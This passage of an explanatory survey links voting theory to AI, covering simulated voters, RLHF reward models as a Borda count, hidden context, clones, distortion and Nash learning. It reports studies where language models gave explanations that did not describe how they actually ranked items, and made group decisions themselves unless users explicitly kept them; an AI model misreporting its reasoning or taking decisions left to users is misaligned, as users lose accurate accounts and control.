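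Without descriptions of individual students, GPT-4's collective ranking of the projects had a Kendall tau of 0.39 with the students' ranking. Adding descriptions of their interests and home districts raised this to 0.54, which still left about 23 percent of project pairs in the wrong order. LLaMA-2 reached only 0.12. GPT-4 also overused the descriptions, giving more votes to projects in a student's own district and favourite category than the students did. Reversing the list of projects changed both models' collective results, even though the models generated plausible explanations for each simulated voter's choices.

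Collective results can be much more accurate than individual predictions. In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) used language models to simulate more than 50,000 voters in 363 elections. The models matched people's choices 84.5 percent of the time in two-candidate American elections, but only about 6 percent of the time in a real Swiss vote on city projects. Under two rules designed to give groups of voters a proportional share of the budget, the collective outcomes matched about 70 percent of the time. A conventional neural network trained on the same personal details did slightly better than the language models.

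These studies used models that are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) extends the approach from citizens to Swiss political parties by building a model of each lawmaker from parliamentary records. The lawmakers' models then deliberate to produce a party position instead of casting ballots.

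### When the errors point the same way

A single language model that predicts everybody's vote can make the same mistake about thousands of people, whereas models fitted separately to each person may make fairly independent errors.

Suppose 52 percent of a large population prefers a to b, and a system predicts 85 percent of individual votes correctly. If it is equally likely to mispredict either side's supporters, a's predicted share is 51.4 percent and a still wins. But if two thirds of the mistakes count a's supporters as b's, a's predicted share is 47 percent and b wins. The Borda count gives the same wrong result, and adding more voters makes that result more certain.

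Newer models make errors of this kind. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) reports how Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Llama 3.1 model predicted the votes of thousands of American survey respondents. Both models predicted about 85 percent of the 2020 votes correctly, and their overall vote shares were within about three percentage points of the reported ones. Yet Claude's predicted Democratic share was 10.6 points too low among men and 3.5 points too high among women. Across three elections, Claude's predicted gap between men and women was about three times the real one.

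Taking the majority of five answers didn't correct Claude's mistakes, because it gave the same answer all five times for more than 99 percent of respondents. Instructing it to represent racial groups fairly made its errors worse. The error for Native Americans in 2020 rose from about 12 to 26 points, although that group had only 89 respondents. Leaving gender out of the voter descriptions reduced Claude's largest gender error by 42 percent with almost no loss of accuracy. But leaving out race increased the error for Black voters, whose predicted Democratic share fell to 18.5 points below the reported share.

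*Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) reproduces the party shares in the 2021 Czech election with little overall error, but explicitly does not claim to predict how individuals vote. Matching the totals may be enough to study an electorate, but not to cast ballots on people's behalf. Both 2026 studies predict only a choice of party, so neither shows how well current models would predict a person's ranking of two dozen city projects.

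## Reward models as a form of Borda count

In virtual democracy, software fills in the ballots for an explicit vote. The usual way of training language models on people's preferences also combines many people's judgements into one ordering, but without ballots. Under idealised conditions, that ordering is the Borda ranking.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators read a prompt and two outputs from a language model, then choose the output they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each output a score. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), developers often build the reward model by replacing the final layer of a pretrained language model with one that produces a single number. They then adjust the original language model to produce high-scoring outputs more often, with a penalty for moving too far from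 its earlier behaviour.

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that training a reward model is very different from holding an election. The possible outputs are unlimited, each annotator compares only a few of them, and the reward model must also score outputs that no annotator has seen.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models assume that the probability of someone preferring output y to output z is

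σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

and r is the reward. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a gap of 1 gives about 73 percent. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which is the Plackett-Luce model for two alternatives. Only differences between rewards matter, so adding the same number to every reward changes nothing.

Training fits the rewards by maximum likelihood, which means minimising a total loss to which each comparison contributes −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

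If one set of rewards had generated everyone's choices, fitting a reward model would be ordinary statistical estimation, and plurality, Copeland and Borda would all rank the same output first. When annotators disagree about what is good, there may be no single set of rewards that fits their choices, and training still has to combine their conflicting preferences into one.

### The theorem and its proof

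Halpern and colleagues identify the rule that settles it. Take a single prompt and assume three things:

- Developers draw both outputs in each comparison independently from the same pool, in which output z has share D(z).
- They have unlimited comparisons, so they know the exact share P(y, z) of people who prefer y to z. An output compared with itself counts as a tie, so P(y, y) is one half.
- The reward model can give each output any reward, regardless of the others.

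The Borda score of y is its average share of the votes against an output drawn from the pool:

Borda(y) = sum over z of D(z) × P(y, z).

By the theorem, if the loss has a minimum, the rewards at that minimum rank the outputs in the same order as their Borda scores.

To prove it, change the reward of one output y slightly and leave the others fixed. The loss then changes at the rate

D(y) × sum over z of D(z) × [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z)].

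At the minimum this rate is zero for every output in the pool, which means that

Borda(y) = sum over z of D(z) × σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The left side is the share of comparisons that y wins, and the right side is the share that the model predicts it will win. Let f(t) be the sum over z of D(z) × σ(t − r(z)). Every term increases with t, so f does too. The equation becomes Borda(y) = f(r(y)), with the same f for every output, so an output with a higher reward also has a higher Borda score.

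In the five-voter profile (two voters with a, c, b and three with b, a, c), the Borda scores are 0.63 for a, 0.57 for b and 0.30 for c if all three are equally common in the pool. These differ from the earlier 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 because each alternative is now also compared with itself, which counts as a tie. The fitted rewards are 1.55 for a, 1.24 for b and 0 for c, so a ranks above b even though three of the five voters prefer b to a.

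| | Actual share of voters | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 40% | 58% |
| a over c | 100% | 82% |
| b over c | 60% | 78% |

Every prediction is wrong, and the model reverses the majority between a and b. But the predictions for each alternative add up to the correct total. For example, a's win percentages in its two comparisons add up to 140 in both columns.

Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on ranking players in tournaments. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and so did Lester Ford in 1957. All four assumed that a Bradley-Terry model had generated the results. Lowell Anderson and three co-authors stated the theorem in close to its present form in 2009. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied it to RLHF and added a small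 penalty for large rewards, which guarantees that a minimum exists even when one output wins every comparison.

The last stage of training can turn a small lead in reward into a large difference in probability. In the ideal case, the probability of each output becomes proportional to its old probability times e^(k × reward), where a larger k means a weaker penalty for changing the model. a's lead of 0.31 over b multiplies the odds of a against b by about 1.4 when k = 1 and by about 21 when k = 10.

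### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that influences annotators' choices but isn't part of the reward model's input. In their main example, a company's chatbot helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so training on their answers makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This helps the majority slightly but badly hurts the students who need the grant to afford college.

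Suppose reading about the grant lowers utility by one unit for 80 percent of users and raises it by ten units for the other 20 percent. Mentioning the grant then raises average utility by 1.2, but users prefer the answer that omits it by 80 to 20. A reward model that received each student's family income as input could score the same answer differently for different students.

Hidden context does not cause this damage when people's utilities vary around the average in the same random way for every output, because the Borda order then matches the order of average utilities. A simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues breaks this condition. The alternatives are numbers from 0 to 1. Each number below 0.8 is worth its own value to everyone, while each number above 0.8 is worth twice its value to half the people and nothing to the rest. The number 0.9 has an average utility of 0.9 but a Borda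 score of 0.5, which is lower than the number 0.5's Borda score of 0.6. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda scores, not the average utilities.

Hidden context also affects real training data. In one public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, annotators judged half the comparisons by which reply was more helpful and half by which was less harmful, but a reward model trained on all of them isn't given the standard used for each comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested such models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply.

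| Training data | Scored the harmful reply higher | Picked the more helpful reply to harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each output a range of possible scores instead of one. A wide range suggests that people disagree about the output or that standards conflict. In one version, judging each output by the bottom of its range reduced the jailbreak figure to 13.4 percent, with helpfulness at 66.2 percent. This caution makes sense when one of the two standards is safety, but if the hidden context is a difference in taste, it would penalise any output that a minority strongly dislikes.

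Like voters in a Borda count, annotators also have a reason to misreport their preferences, for example by ranking a strong rival to their favourite last. Dai and Fleisig consider this problem less pressing in RLHF because there are so many possible outputs. That seems right for individuals paid to label random pairs, but less so for an organised group that wants to change how a model treats one topic.

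### The pool of outputs

The Borda score of an output depends on what else is in the pool. If c makes up a share s of the pool in the five-voter profile, then

a's score − b's score = 0.4 × s − 0.1 × (1 − s).

This is positive only if s is more than one fifth, no matter how the rest of the pool is split between a and b. In the table, the split is equal.

| Share of c in the pool | a's score | b's score | Higher reward |
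|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.51 | 0.56 | b |
| 20% | 0.56 | 0.56 | tie |
| 33% | 0.63 | 0.57 | a |
| 60% | 0.78 | 0.58 | a |

The voters' preferences are the same in every row. Including c helps a more than b because all five voters prefer a to c, while only three prefer b to c. In RLHF, a language model usually generates the pool of outputs, so its tendencies partly determine which output counts as the annotators' favorite. A developer who claims that a reward model represents its annotators should therefore be able to explain why the pool contained those outputs.

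The theorem also needs the two outputs in a pair to be independent draws. If developers tend to pair certain outputs, each output's predicted win rate still matches its actual one, but different outputs face different mixes of opponents. The function f then differs from one output to the next, so the rewards need not follow any single Borda score. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, raise this problem for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits a Bradley-Terry model to users' choices between two anonymous chatbots. The leaderboard deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often, and they find that the ranking can be very sensitive to such decisions about which models to show.

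### Majority labels

Many developers ask several annotators about each pair and keep only the majority's answer, treating dissent as noise. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the voting rule. Each P(y, z) becomes 1 or 0, so an output's score is the share of the pool that it beats by majority. If every output is equally common, this is the Copeland rule, under which b wins in the five-voter profile.

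Small panels fall in between. Suppose a large population has the same preferences as the five voters, and developers draw a new panel at random for each comparison. With three annotators per panel, a majority prefers b to a about 65 percent of the time, and a still gets the highest reward. With five, the figure is about 68 percent, and b overtakes a. Paying for two more labels per pair may look like quality control, but it can change which output wins.

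### When everyone agrees and the reward does not

If every voter prefers one alternative to another, the Borda count ranks the preferred one higher. This guarantee doesn't hold for reward models that can't set each output's reward independently.

The simplest case is a linear reward, a weighted sum of an output's features, like the utilities in the Moral Machine system. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) illustrates the restriction with three outputs whose only feature has the values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can rank them in increasing or decreasing order of that value, but it can't produce the other four rankings.

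Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that the usual training methods for linear rewards, including Bradley-Terry, can overrule a unanimous preference. A version of their example has two features and six outputs:

| Output | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| a and its near-twin a′ | 2 and 1.99 | 1 and 1 |
| b and its near-twin b′ | 1 and 0.99 | 1 and 1 |
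| c and its near-twin c′ | 0 and −0.01 | 0 and 0.02 |

Two thirds of the annotators value both features equally, so they rank the outputs a, a′, b, b′, c′, c. The other third want as little as possible of the first feature and don't care about the second, so they rank them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. Everyone prefers c′ to c. But the best Bradley-Terry fit gives c′ a lower reward than c, because c′ has slightly less of the first feature, which has a weight of about 0.46, while the second has a weight of only about 0.02.

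Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute this to a limit on how large the weights can grow. When annotators disagree, larger weights increase the loss on every comparison where the model contradicts someone. Fitting the model therefore uses the limited weights where they reduce the loss most, on the many comparisons between outputs that are far apart. Ranking c′ and c correctly would barely reduce the loss because the two are so close.

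The problem can still occur with more flexible rewards. Hollender and Kraiczy show this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with suitable limits on their parameters. Using only majority labels doesn't help either, since Ge and colleagues prove that every linear rule based on majorities alone violates unanimity in some case.

Ge and colleagues repair this with a new rule that fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the outputs that a linear reward could place there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the highest Copeland score. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the Bradley-Terry loss and change the data instead. Under their assumptions, a linear reward respects unanimous preferences if the differences between compared outputs all have the same length and are spread evenly across all directions, though it can still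 contradict majority preferences.

These proofs show that failures are possible but don't establish that they are common. Large reward models also learn their own features, so they are far more flexible than a weighted sum of fixed features. Nasipuri and colleagues provide some evidence from real annotators. Their method, which penalises a linear reward for contradicting unanimous or majority preferences, produced about 16 percent fewer of these contradictions than a linear Bradley-Terry fit. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that unanimity matters most when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, because a large group of people will rarely agree completely. It would be hard to defend giving a higher reward to an output that does worse on every principle.

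### Near-duplicates in training

Language models often produce the same answer in many different wordings. Each wording counts as a separate alternative in reward modeling, so the Borda count's weakness with clones becomes a practical problem. In the five-voter profile, adding four paraphrases of b reduces c's share of the pool to one seventh, and b overtakes a. Adding paraphrases of c would increase a's lead.

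Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), prove that standard reward training is sensitive to such near-copies and propose weighting each output by its uniqueness. They treat all possible outputs as points in a space where similar outputs are close together, and an output's weight is the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other output in the pool. Ten paraphrases together then have roughly the weight that one would have had alone. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two outputs' weights, so the fitted rewards follow a weighted average of win rates instead of the plain one. In an experiment with neural networks, near-copies affected the standard method significantly more than the weighted one.

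Halpern and colleagues stress that the repair works only relative to the chosen measure of distance between outputs. Two medical answers that differ in one digit of a dose may be close by most measures of wording, but one could kill the patient. The proof excludes such cases by assuming that small changes to an output have only small effects on people's preferences.

For the same reason, uniqueness weights don't stop the trick of adding the park without benches. Everyone preferred the original park to this inferior copy, so the two weren't near-duplicates in this sense. Even if a and c each get a quarter of the total weight and b gets half, a beats b by 0.575 to 0.55.

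### How much utility can be lost

Gölz and colleagues measure a rule's worst-case loss as distortion, the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility under the rule, so a distortion of 1 is perfect. They calculate it for populations in which each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and prefers y to z with probability σ(β × (u(y) − u(z))). People choose what they like better more reliably when β is larger.

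Their results depend on the quantity

B = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below B when there are many alternatives. The Borda count's distortion is at most B².

| β | Lower limit for any method (B) | Upper limit for Borda (B²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

The lower limit comes from populations whose comparisons give no information about which output is best. Let β be 5, and suppose 20 percent of people give one special output a utility of 1 and every other output 0. The remaining 80 percent give the special output 0 and every other output 0.1. The minority nearly always chooses the special output, while the majority rejects it only 62 percent of the time because its preference is weak. Every comparison therefore splits almost exactly evenly. The special output has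 an average utility of 0.20 and the others 0.08, but the data don't show which output is special.

Gölz and colleagues show that for large β, Borda's worst case is at least about β, twice the lower limit. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* later reduced the upper limit at β = 10 from 25 to about 10, so Borda's worst case there is probably close to twice the best possible, which is a modest disadvantage. At β = 1, Borda can't be far from optimal.

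These limits assume that training can move the language model all the way to the Borda winner. The penalty for changing the model makes RLHF's worst-case distortion much larger, and it can grow exponentially in β. In Gölz and colleagues' example, nearly every comparison in the data involves an output c that the original model almost never produces. Outputs a and b both usually lose to c. The majority likes a slightly and gets nothing from b, but a tiny minority loves b, which gives b a few more wins over c than a gets, and so a higher reward. Since the model can't learn to produce c often, training favors b over a, even though almost nobody wants b.

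The example depends on a large mismatch between the pool and the model's own outputs. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match, so developers have a good reason to collect comparisons on outputs the model would produce.

### Nash learning from human feedback

An alternative method, Nash learning from human feedback, treats training as a game between two language models instead of giving each output a reward. Each model produces an output for the same prompt, and the model whose output people prefer wins. The method looks for an equilibrium, a model that no opponent can beat more than half the time, usually by training the model against versions of itself. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the result is a maximal lottery when there is a single prompt and no penalty for changing the model.

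Nash learning attains the lower limit B exactly. The proof by Gölz and colleagues uses the fact that the equilibrium model wins at least half its comparisons against every opponent, including the model with the highest average utility. Straight lines bound the curve σ from above and below, so a win rate of at least one half implies that the equilibrium model's average utility is at least 1/B of the best possible. The proof for Borda has to apply this kind of bound twice, which gives B². Nash learning's guarantee holds however developers sample the pairs and however closely the model must stay to its original behaviour, as long as it is compared with models under the same restriction.

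Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue for maximal lotteries mostly on the basis of how they treat majorities. In the five-voter profile, a maximal lottery picks b regardless of c's share of the pool, because it uses each head-to-head result without averaging over opponents. When majorities form a cycle, it spreads its choices over the outputs in the cycle, whereas a reward model may favour one of them because of random variation in training.

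Maximal lotteries also have weaknesses. Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies of an output can affect them, however close the copies are, although exact copies don't. Someone who doesn't think a bare majority should decide will also see little advantage in a method that always follows the majority.

### Answering in proportion

If 51 percent of people prefer one answer and 49 percent prefer another, both RLHF and Nash learning train the model to give the first answer every time, apart from the effect of the penalty. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that this leaves almost half the population unrepresented and that a tiny change in opinion would reverse the result. They want the model to give each answer about as often as people rank it first.

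Pairwise comparisons set an upper limit on how many people rank an answer first, though they don't reveal the actual number. If 40 percent prefer a to b, at most 40 percent can have a as their favourite. Kim and colleagues take each answer's lowest vote share against any rival as its limit, then make each answer's probability proportional to its limit. In the five-voter profile, the limits are 40 percent for a, 60 percent for b and zero for c, which equal their shares of first choices.

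The match isn't always so good. Among the 21 voters who ranked p, q, r and s, the limits are 8, 10, 11 and 0 votes.

| | p | q | r | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of first choices | 38% | 33% | 29% | 0% |
| Probability under the method | 28% | 34% | 38% | 0% |

The method gives the most weight to r, the Condorcet winner, although p has the most first choices. No method based on pairwise comparisons can always reproduce the shares exactly, because different populations can produce the same comparisons.

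Kim and colleagues tested the idea on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. RLHF's recommendations beat a randomly chosen film in 78 percent of comparisons, and Nash learning's did so in 77 percent. RLHF should do best on this measure, since the win rate is the Borda score. But under both methods, at least one group's favourite film had no chance of being recommended. The proportional method won only 60 percent of comparisons, but it gave every group's favourite at least 49 percent of the probability that would match the group's size. A group that misreported its preferences raised its favourite's probability by an average of 6 percentage points under RLHF, but by less than 0.1 under a version of the proportional method.

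Proportional answers suit questions like which film to watch. They are harder to justify when some answers are dangerous or false, because if 20 percent of annotators were mistaken, the model would give the wrong answer about 20 percent of the time. On a contested moral question, the method would represent the population fairly over thousands of conversations, but each user would get one side's answer at random.

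### The case for broadly acceptable outputs

The Borda count looks best when developers need one default answer for everybody, as they often do. Halpern and colleagues explain that it rewards outputs that do fairly well against many others and marks down polarising ones. For a chatbot with millions of users who disagree about politics and religion, an answer that few people find unacceptable has an advantage over one that a narrow majority loves. The standard criticism is that this favours bland answers, though blandness is a bigger fault in a poem than in a reply about abortion.

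However, the Borda count doesn't always choose the compromise. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) gives an example that amounts to three voters, two with the ranking a, c, b and one with b, c, a. Everyone's second choice is c, but the Borda count gives a four points, c three and b two. Suppose each voter values their first choice at 1, their second at 0.9 and their last at 0. Then c provides a total utility of 2.7 and a only 2. Majority rule also chooses a, so replacing Borda with Nash learning wouldn't help. To learn that c is nearly as good as each voter's favourite, developers would have to ask how good the outputs are as well as which is better.

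## Language models asked to combine preferences

Reward models combine annotators' preferences during training. Users can also give a trained language model several people's ratings or opinions and ask what the group should choose. They usually don't specify a voting rule, but any single answer resolves the disagreement in some way. One can therefore treat the model as an unknown voting rule and try to infer the rule from its answers.

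The theorem linking reward models to the Borda count concerns how training weighs comparisons of outputs. It doesn't settle which rule a model will use when asked to combine people's preferences. A model trained that way could still choose a group's restaurant by majority vote.

### Neural networks trained on election results

An older experiment seemed to show that neural networks favour the Borda count. Burka, Puppe and colleagues (2016), in *Neural networks would ‘vote’ according to Borda’s Rule*, trained small networks on simulated elections with three to five alternatives and seven to eleven voters. Each network received every voter's pairwise preferences and the winner under one rule, then picked winners in 1,000 new elections. With five alternatives and eleven voters, the results were:

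| Winners used in training | Matched Borda | Matched Copeland | Matched plurality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet | 93.7% | 87.6% | 69.4% |
| Borda | 95.7% | 87.1% | 68.6% |
| Plurality | 94.4% | 89.3% | 72.3% |

Even networks trained only on plurality winners matched Borda far more often than plurality. Borda was the closest rule in 26 of the 27 combinations of these three kinds of training and nine election sizes.

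Most of the elections were easy, however, because only about 20 to 60 in each 1,000 had a Condorcet winner that differed from a unique Borda winner. In those elections, networks trained on Condorcet winners chose the Borda winner 68 percent of the time with four alternatives and eleven voters, but only 23 percent with three alternatives and seven voters. An earlier version of the paper, *And the winner is ... Chevalier de Borda*, also compares these choices with 2-approval voting, which elects the alternative that the most voters rank in their top two. That rule fitted the networks' choices at least as well as Borda in five of six set-ups. It had some advantage because it often produces ties, and choosing any tied winner counted as a match.

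Burka and colleagues acknowledge that the Borda count may simply suit the network's structure. A Borda score is a sum of pairwise votes, which is easy for a network to compute. To count first places, the network must detect whether each voter ranks an alternative above all its rivals. With eleven voters and five alternatives, the obvious method needs 55 detectors, but the network had only 15 hidden units.

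Suppose a network can compute only a weighted sum of the pairwise votes. Voters are interchangeable in the random elections, so the best weights are the same for every voter. Alternatives are interchangeable too, so in x's score, every comparison between x and a rival gets the same weight. A comparison between two rivals, y and z, gets no weight, because swapping their names would reverse its effect. The score for x is then an equally weighted sum of its pairwise votes, which is its Borda score. The best weighted sum therefore gives the Borda order whether the training winners were chosen by Borda, Copeland or plurality.

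Networks with a more suitable structure can learn other rules, as this explanation predicts. In *Learning to Elect*, Anil and Bao (2021) used networks designed to take a set of voters as input. These learned to imitate plurality, Copeland and Kemeny as well as Borda, and they worked on election sizes absent from their training. *Learning How to Vote with Principles* (2024) cites similar success with votes on city budgets. The Borda result therefore probably reflects small networks and limited data, and is a poor guide to what a large language model will do.

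### Stated rules and actual recommendations

Research on group recommender systems, which suggest films or restaurants to several people at once, has tested language models more directly. These systems usually start from ratings instead of rankings. Four common rules are:

- **additive**: choose the alternative with the highest total rating;
- **approval**: choose the one with the most ratings above a threshold;
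- **least misery**: choose the one whose lowest rating is highest;
- **most pleasure**: choose the one with the highest single rating.

The additive rule gives the Borda result if everybody's ratings fall in equal steps over the same range.

Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity*, told four small language models which of these rules to apply. The 1,000 invented groups had two to eight members and 5 to 50 alternatives. Accuracy began to fall once there were more than 100 ratings. Worked examples helped with the larger groups, but asking for an explanation did not change accuracy. Grouping the ratings by person instead of by alternative did change accuracy, even though the correct answer stays the same.

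In *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, the same researchers (Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile, 2025) then gave four small models the random ratings of 1,500 four-person groups and asked for a top ten and an explanation, without specifying a rule. The table shows how closely the models' lists matched each rule's list when there were 25 alternatives. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and the top places count most.

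| | Additive | Most pleasure | Least misery | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Mistral NeMo | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Phi-4 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Random list | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The additive rule was usually the best match, but the other rules also scored high because the rules often recommend the same alternatives. A researcher who tested only one rule could easily have concluded that the models followed it.

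The models' explanations did not reliably describe their lists. Gemma's list was closest to the most-pleasure rule, yet 74 percent of its explanations mentioned averaging, which gives the same order as the additive rule here. With 25 alternatives, 76 percent of Llama's explanations referred to popularity without defining it, such as choosing items the group liked. With 75 alternatives, that fell to 23 percent, and 74 percent mentioned averaging. Among Mistral's explanations, 11 percent mentioned diversity with 25 alternatives and 64 percent did with 75, although the alternatives were numbered items with no genres or other descriptions.

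A mismatch doesn't prove that an explanation is false, because a model might average 300 ratings incorrectly. Testing the explanation requires problems small enough for the model to apply every rule correctly.

### Who chooses the rule

*Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus on problems that each gave two people's ratings of five alternatives. When told to apply the additive or least-misery rule, the models found the right winner in all 1,500 trials.

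The main experiment didn't tell the models which rule to use. It used 2,000 profiles, half with random ratings and half with real film ratings. The additive and least-misery rules gave different winners in 1,200 of the profiles. Du gave each model three versions of the request. The first didn't specify who should decide how to combine the ratings. In the second, the users kept that decision and told the model to consult them if reasonable methods led to different choices. In the third, they authorised the model to choose a method and briefly explain it.

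| When the two rules disagreed | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made a recommendation: nobody assigned the decision | 93.3% | 97.9% | 96.1% |
| Made a recommendation: users kept it | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |
| Made a recommendation: model authorised | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Chose the additive winner, random ratings: unassigned / authorised | 95.5% / 79.2% | 43.9% / 52.8% | 59.2% / 81.0% |
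| Chose the additive winner, film ratings: unassigned / authorised | 55.6% / 58.3% | 26.9% / 40.5% | 60.9% / 86.0% |

When users kept the decision, the models almost always explained which alternative each rule would choose and asked which rule to use. When both users had the same favourite, however, the models usually recommended it, with GPT doing so every time, Claude 98.5 percent of the time and Qwen 82.8 percent. When the users' favourites differed but the two rules agreed, the rates were 1 percent for GPT, 65 percent for Claude and 20 percent for Qwen. GPT's low rate there is defensible, since a third rule might have chosen something else.

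An explicit instruction can therefore return the decision to the users. Without one, the models nearly always made the decision themselves, and they didn't follow one consistent rule. GPT chose the additive winner almost every time with random ratings but little more than half the time with film ratings. When authorised to choose a method, Claude and Qwen chose the additive winner more often, but GPT chose it less often on random ratings. Part of the change may come from the request for an explanation, which only the authorised version included. Repeating an identical prompt also changed the choice in 8 percent of cases for GPT, 20 percent for Claude and 10 percent for Qwen.

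Even a choice that matches one of the two rules may have come from another. In one of Du's profiles, the ratings were:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second user | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lowest rating | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Product of the ratings | 0 | 8 | 9 | 16 | 4 |
| Borda score, splitting points for ties | 2.5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 2.5 |

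When authorised to decide, GPT and Qwen chose C, the additive winner, and Claude chose D. Du counts D as consistent with least misery, and Claude's explanation described that rule. But D also wins the Borda count and has the highest product. The experiment shows that the models lack a stable preference between two particular rules. It reveals little about how they would treat a majority, because each group had only two people, who tie whenever they disagree about a pair.

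A developer could instead train a model to choose a voting rule, so that users can see which rule it chose and check the result. *Consensus vs. Dissent* (2026) used people's judgements of fairness, satisfaction and consensus to train two models to select a rule suited to each group. In a study with 284 people, this approach received the highest scores for satisfaction and consensus.

### Sums, products and equal shares

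Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked both people and language models to choose the best compromise among three health proposals. Each proposal gave three equally large groups a benefit, such as cheaper medical visits or extra years of life. The researchers compared the sum of the benefits with their product, known as the Nash product after the mathematician John Nash. In one scenario, two of the proposals reduced the cost of a visit by these amounts in dollars:

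| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal proposal | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Equal proposal | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms, so an increase from 1 to 51 counts for much more than an increase from 51 to 101.

The human participants were Americans recruited online who had passed a chart-reading test. Only 646 of 3,239 applicants passed. The main experiment had 102 people in each of four conditions, and each person judged four scenarios. One condition used only text, and the other three added charts that showed the sum as an area, the product as a volume, or both.

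| | With charts | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Rules disagree: chose the product's winner | 67–76% | 54% |
| Rules disagree: chose the sum's winner | 11–18% | 17% |
| Rules agree: chose their shared winner | 64–76% | 42% |

Random guessing would give 33 percent in each row. Participants clearly preferred the winners under the product, even though one condition used a chart that favoured the sum. The last row suggests that people who had only the text found the task hard.

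The main scenarios used only the values 1, 51 and 101. With three equally large groups, the two rules can clearly disagree only when one proposal gives one group 1 and the others 101, and another gives every group 51. The sum picks the first proposal and the product picks the second. A simple preference for equal shares would lead to the same choices as the product. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which reducing inequality played a fundamental role in people's judgements of fairness.

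Moore and colleagues partly address this. Participants showed the same tendency in a second set of scenarios, with values from 1 to 101, although they saw only the text. People also preferred the options with the highest product to those that maximised the smallest benefit. But in the main scenarios, a sum with a moderate penalty for inequality always led to the same choice as the product. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people reject the plain sum, but weaker evidence that the product describes what they want.

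The researchers then gave the scenarios to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and three weaker models, with written calculation steps in place of the charts. When the rules disagreed, GPT-4 favoured the product even more strongly than people did. When the rules agreed, GPT-4 differed from people. In the main scenarios, it picked the proposal both rules chose more often than chance only if the prompt included the steps for calculating the product. A preference for equal shares might explain this failure, since the proposal both rules chose could be the less equal one. Inability to do the arithmetic doesn't explain it, because GPT-4 could usually find the largest sum or product when asked to. On the second set of scenarios, GPT-4 did better than chance in every condition. Claude 3 Opus performed similarly to GPT-4, and the weaker models were closer to chance.

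Those models are now outdated, and newer results don't show a general preference for the product. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) found that language models allocating resources tended to maximise total benefit, often at the cost of severe inequality, and that social persuasion easily changed their allocations. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) had pairs of agents agree on a level of risk. Both agents moved towards each other, as people do, but the cautious agents moved further than the bold ones, whereas among people the bold partners moved further. Neither study repeats the comparison between sum and product, so it is unclear how current models would answer Moore and colleagues' scenarios.

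### Summaries of opinions

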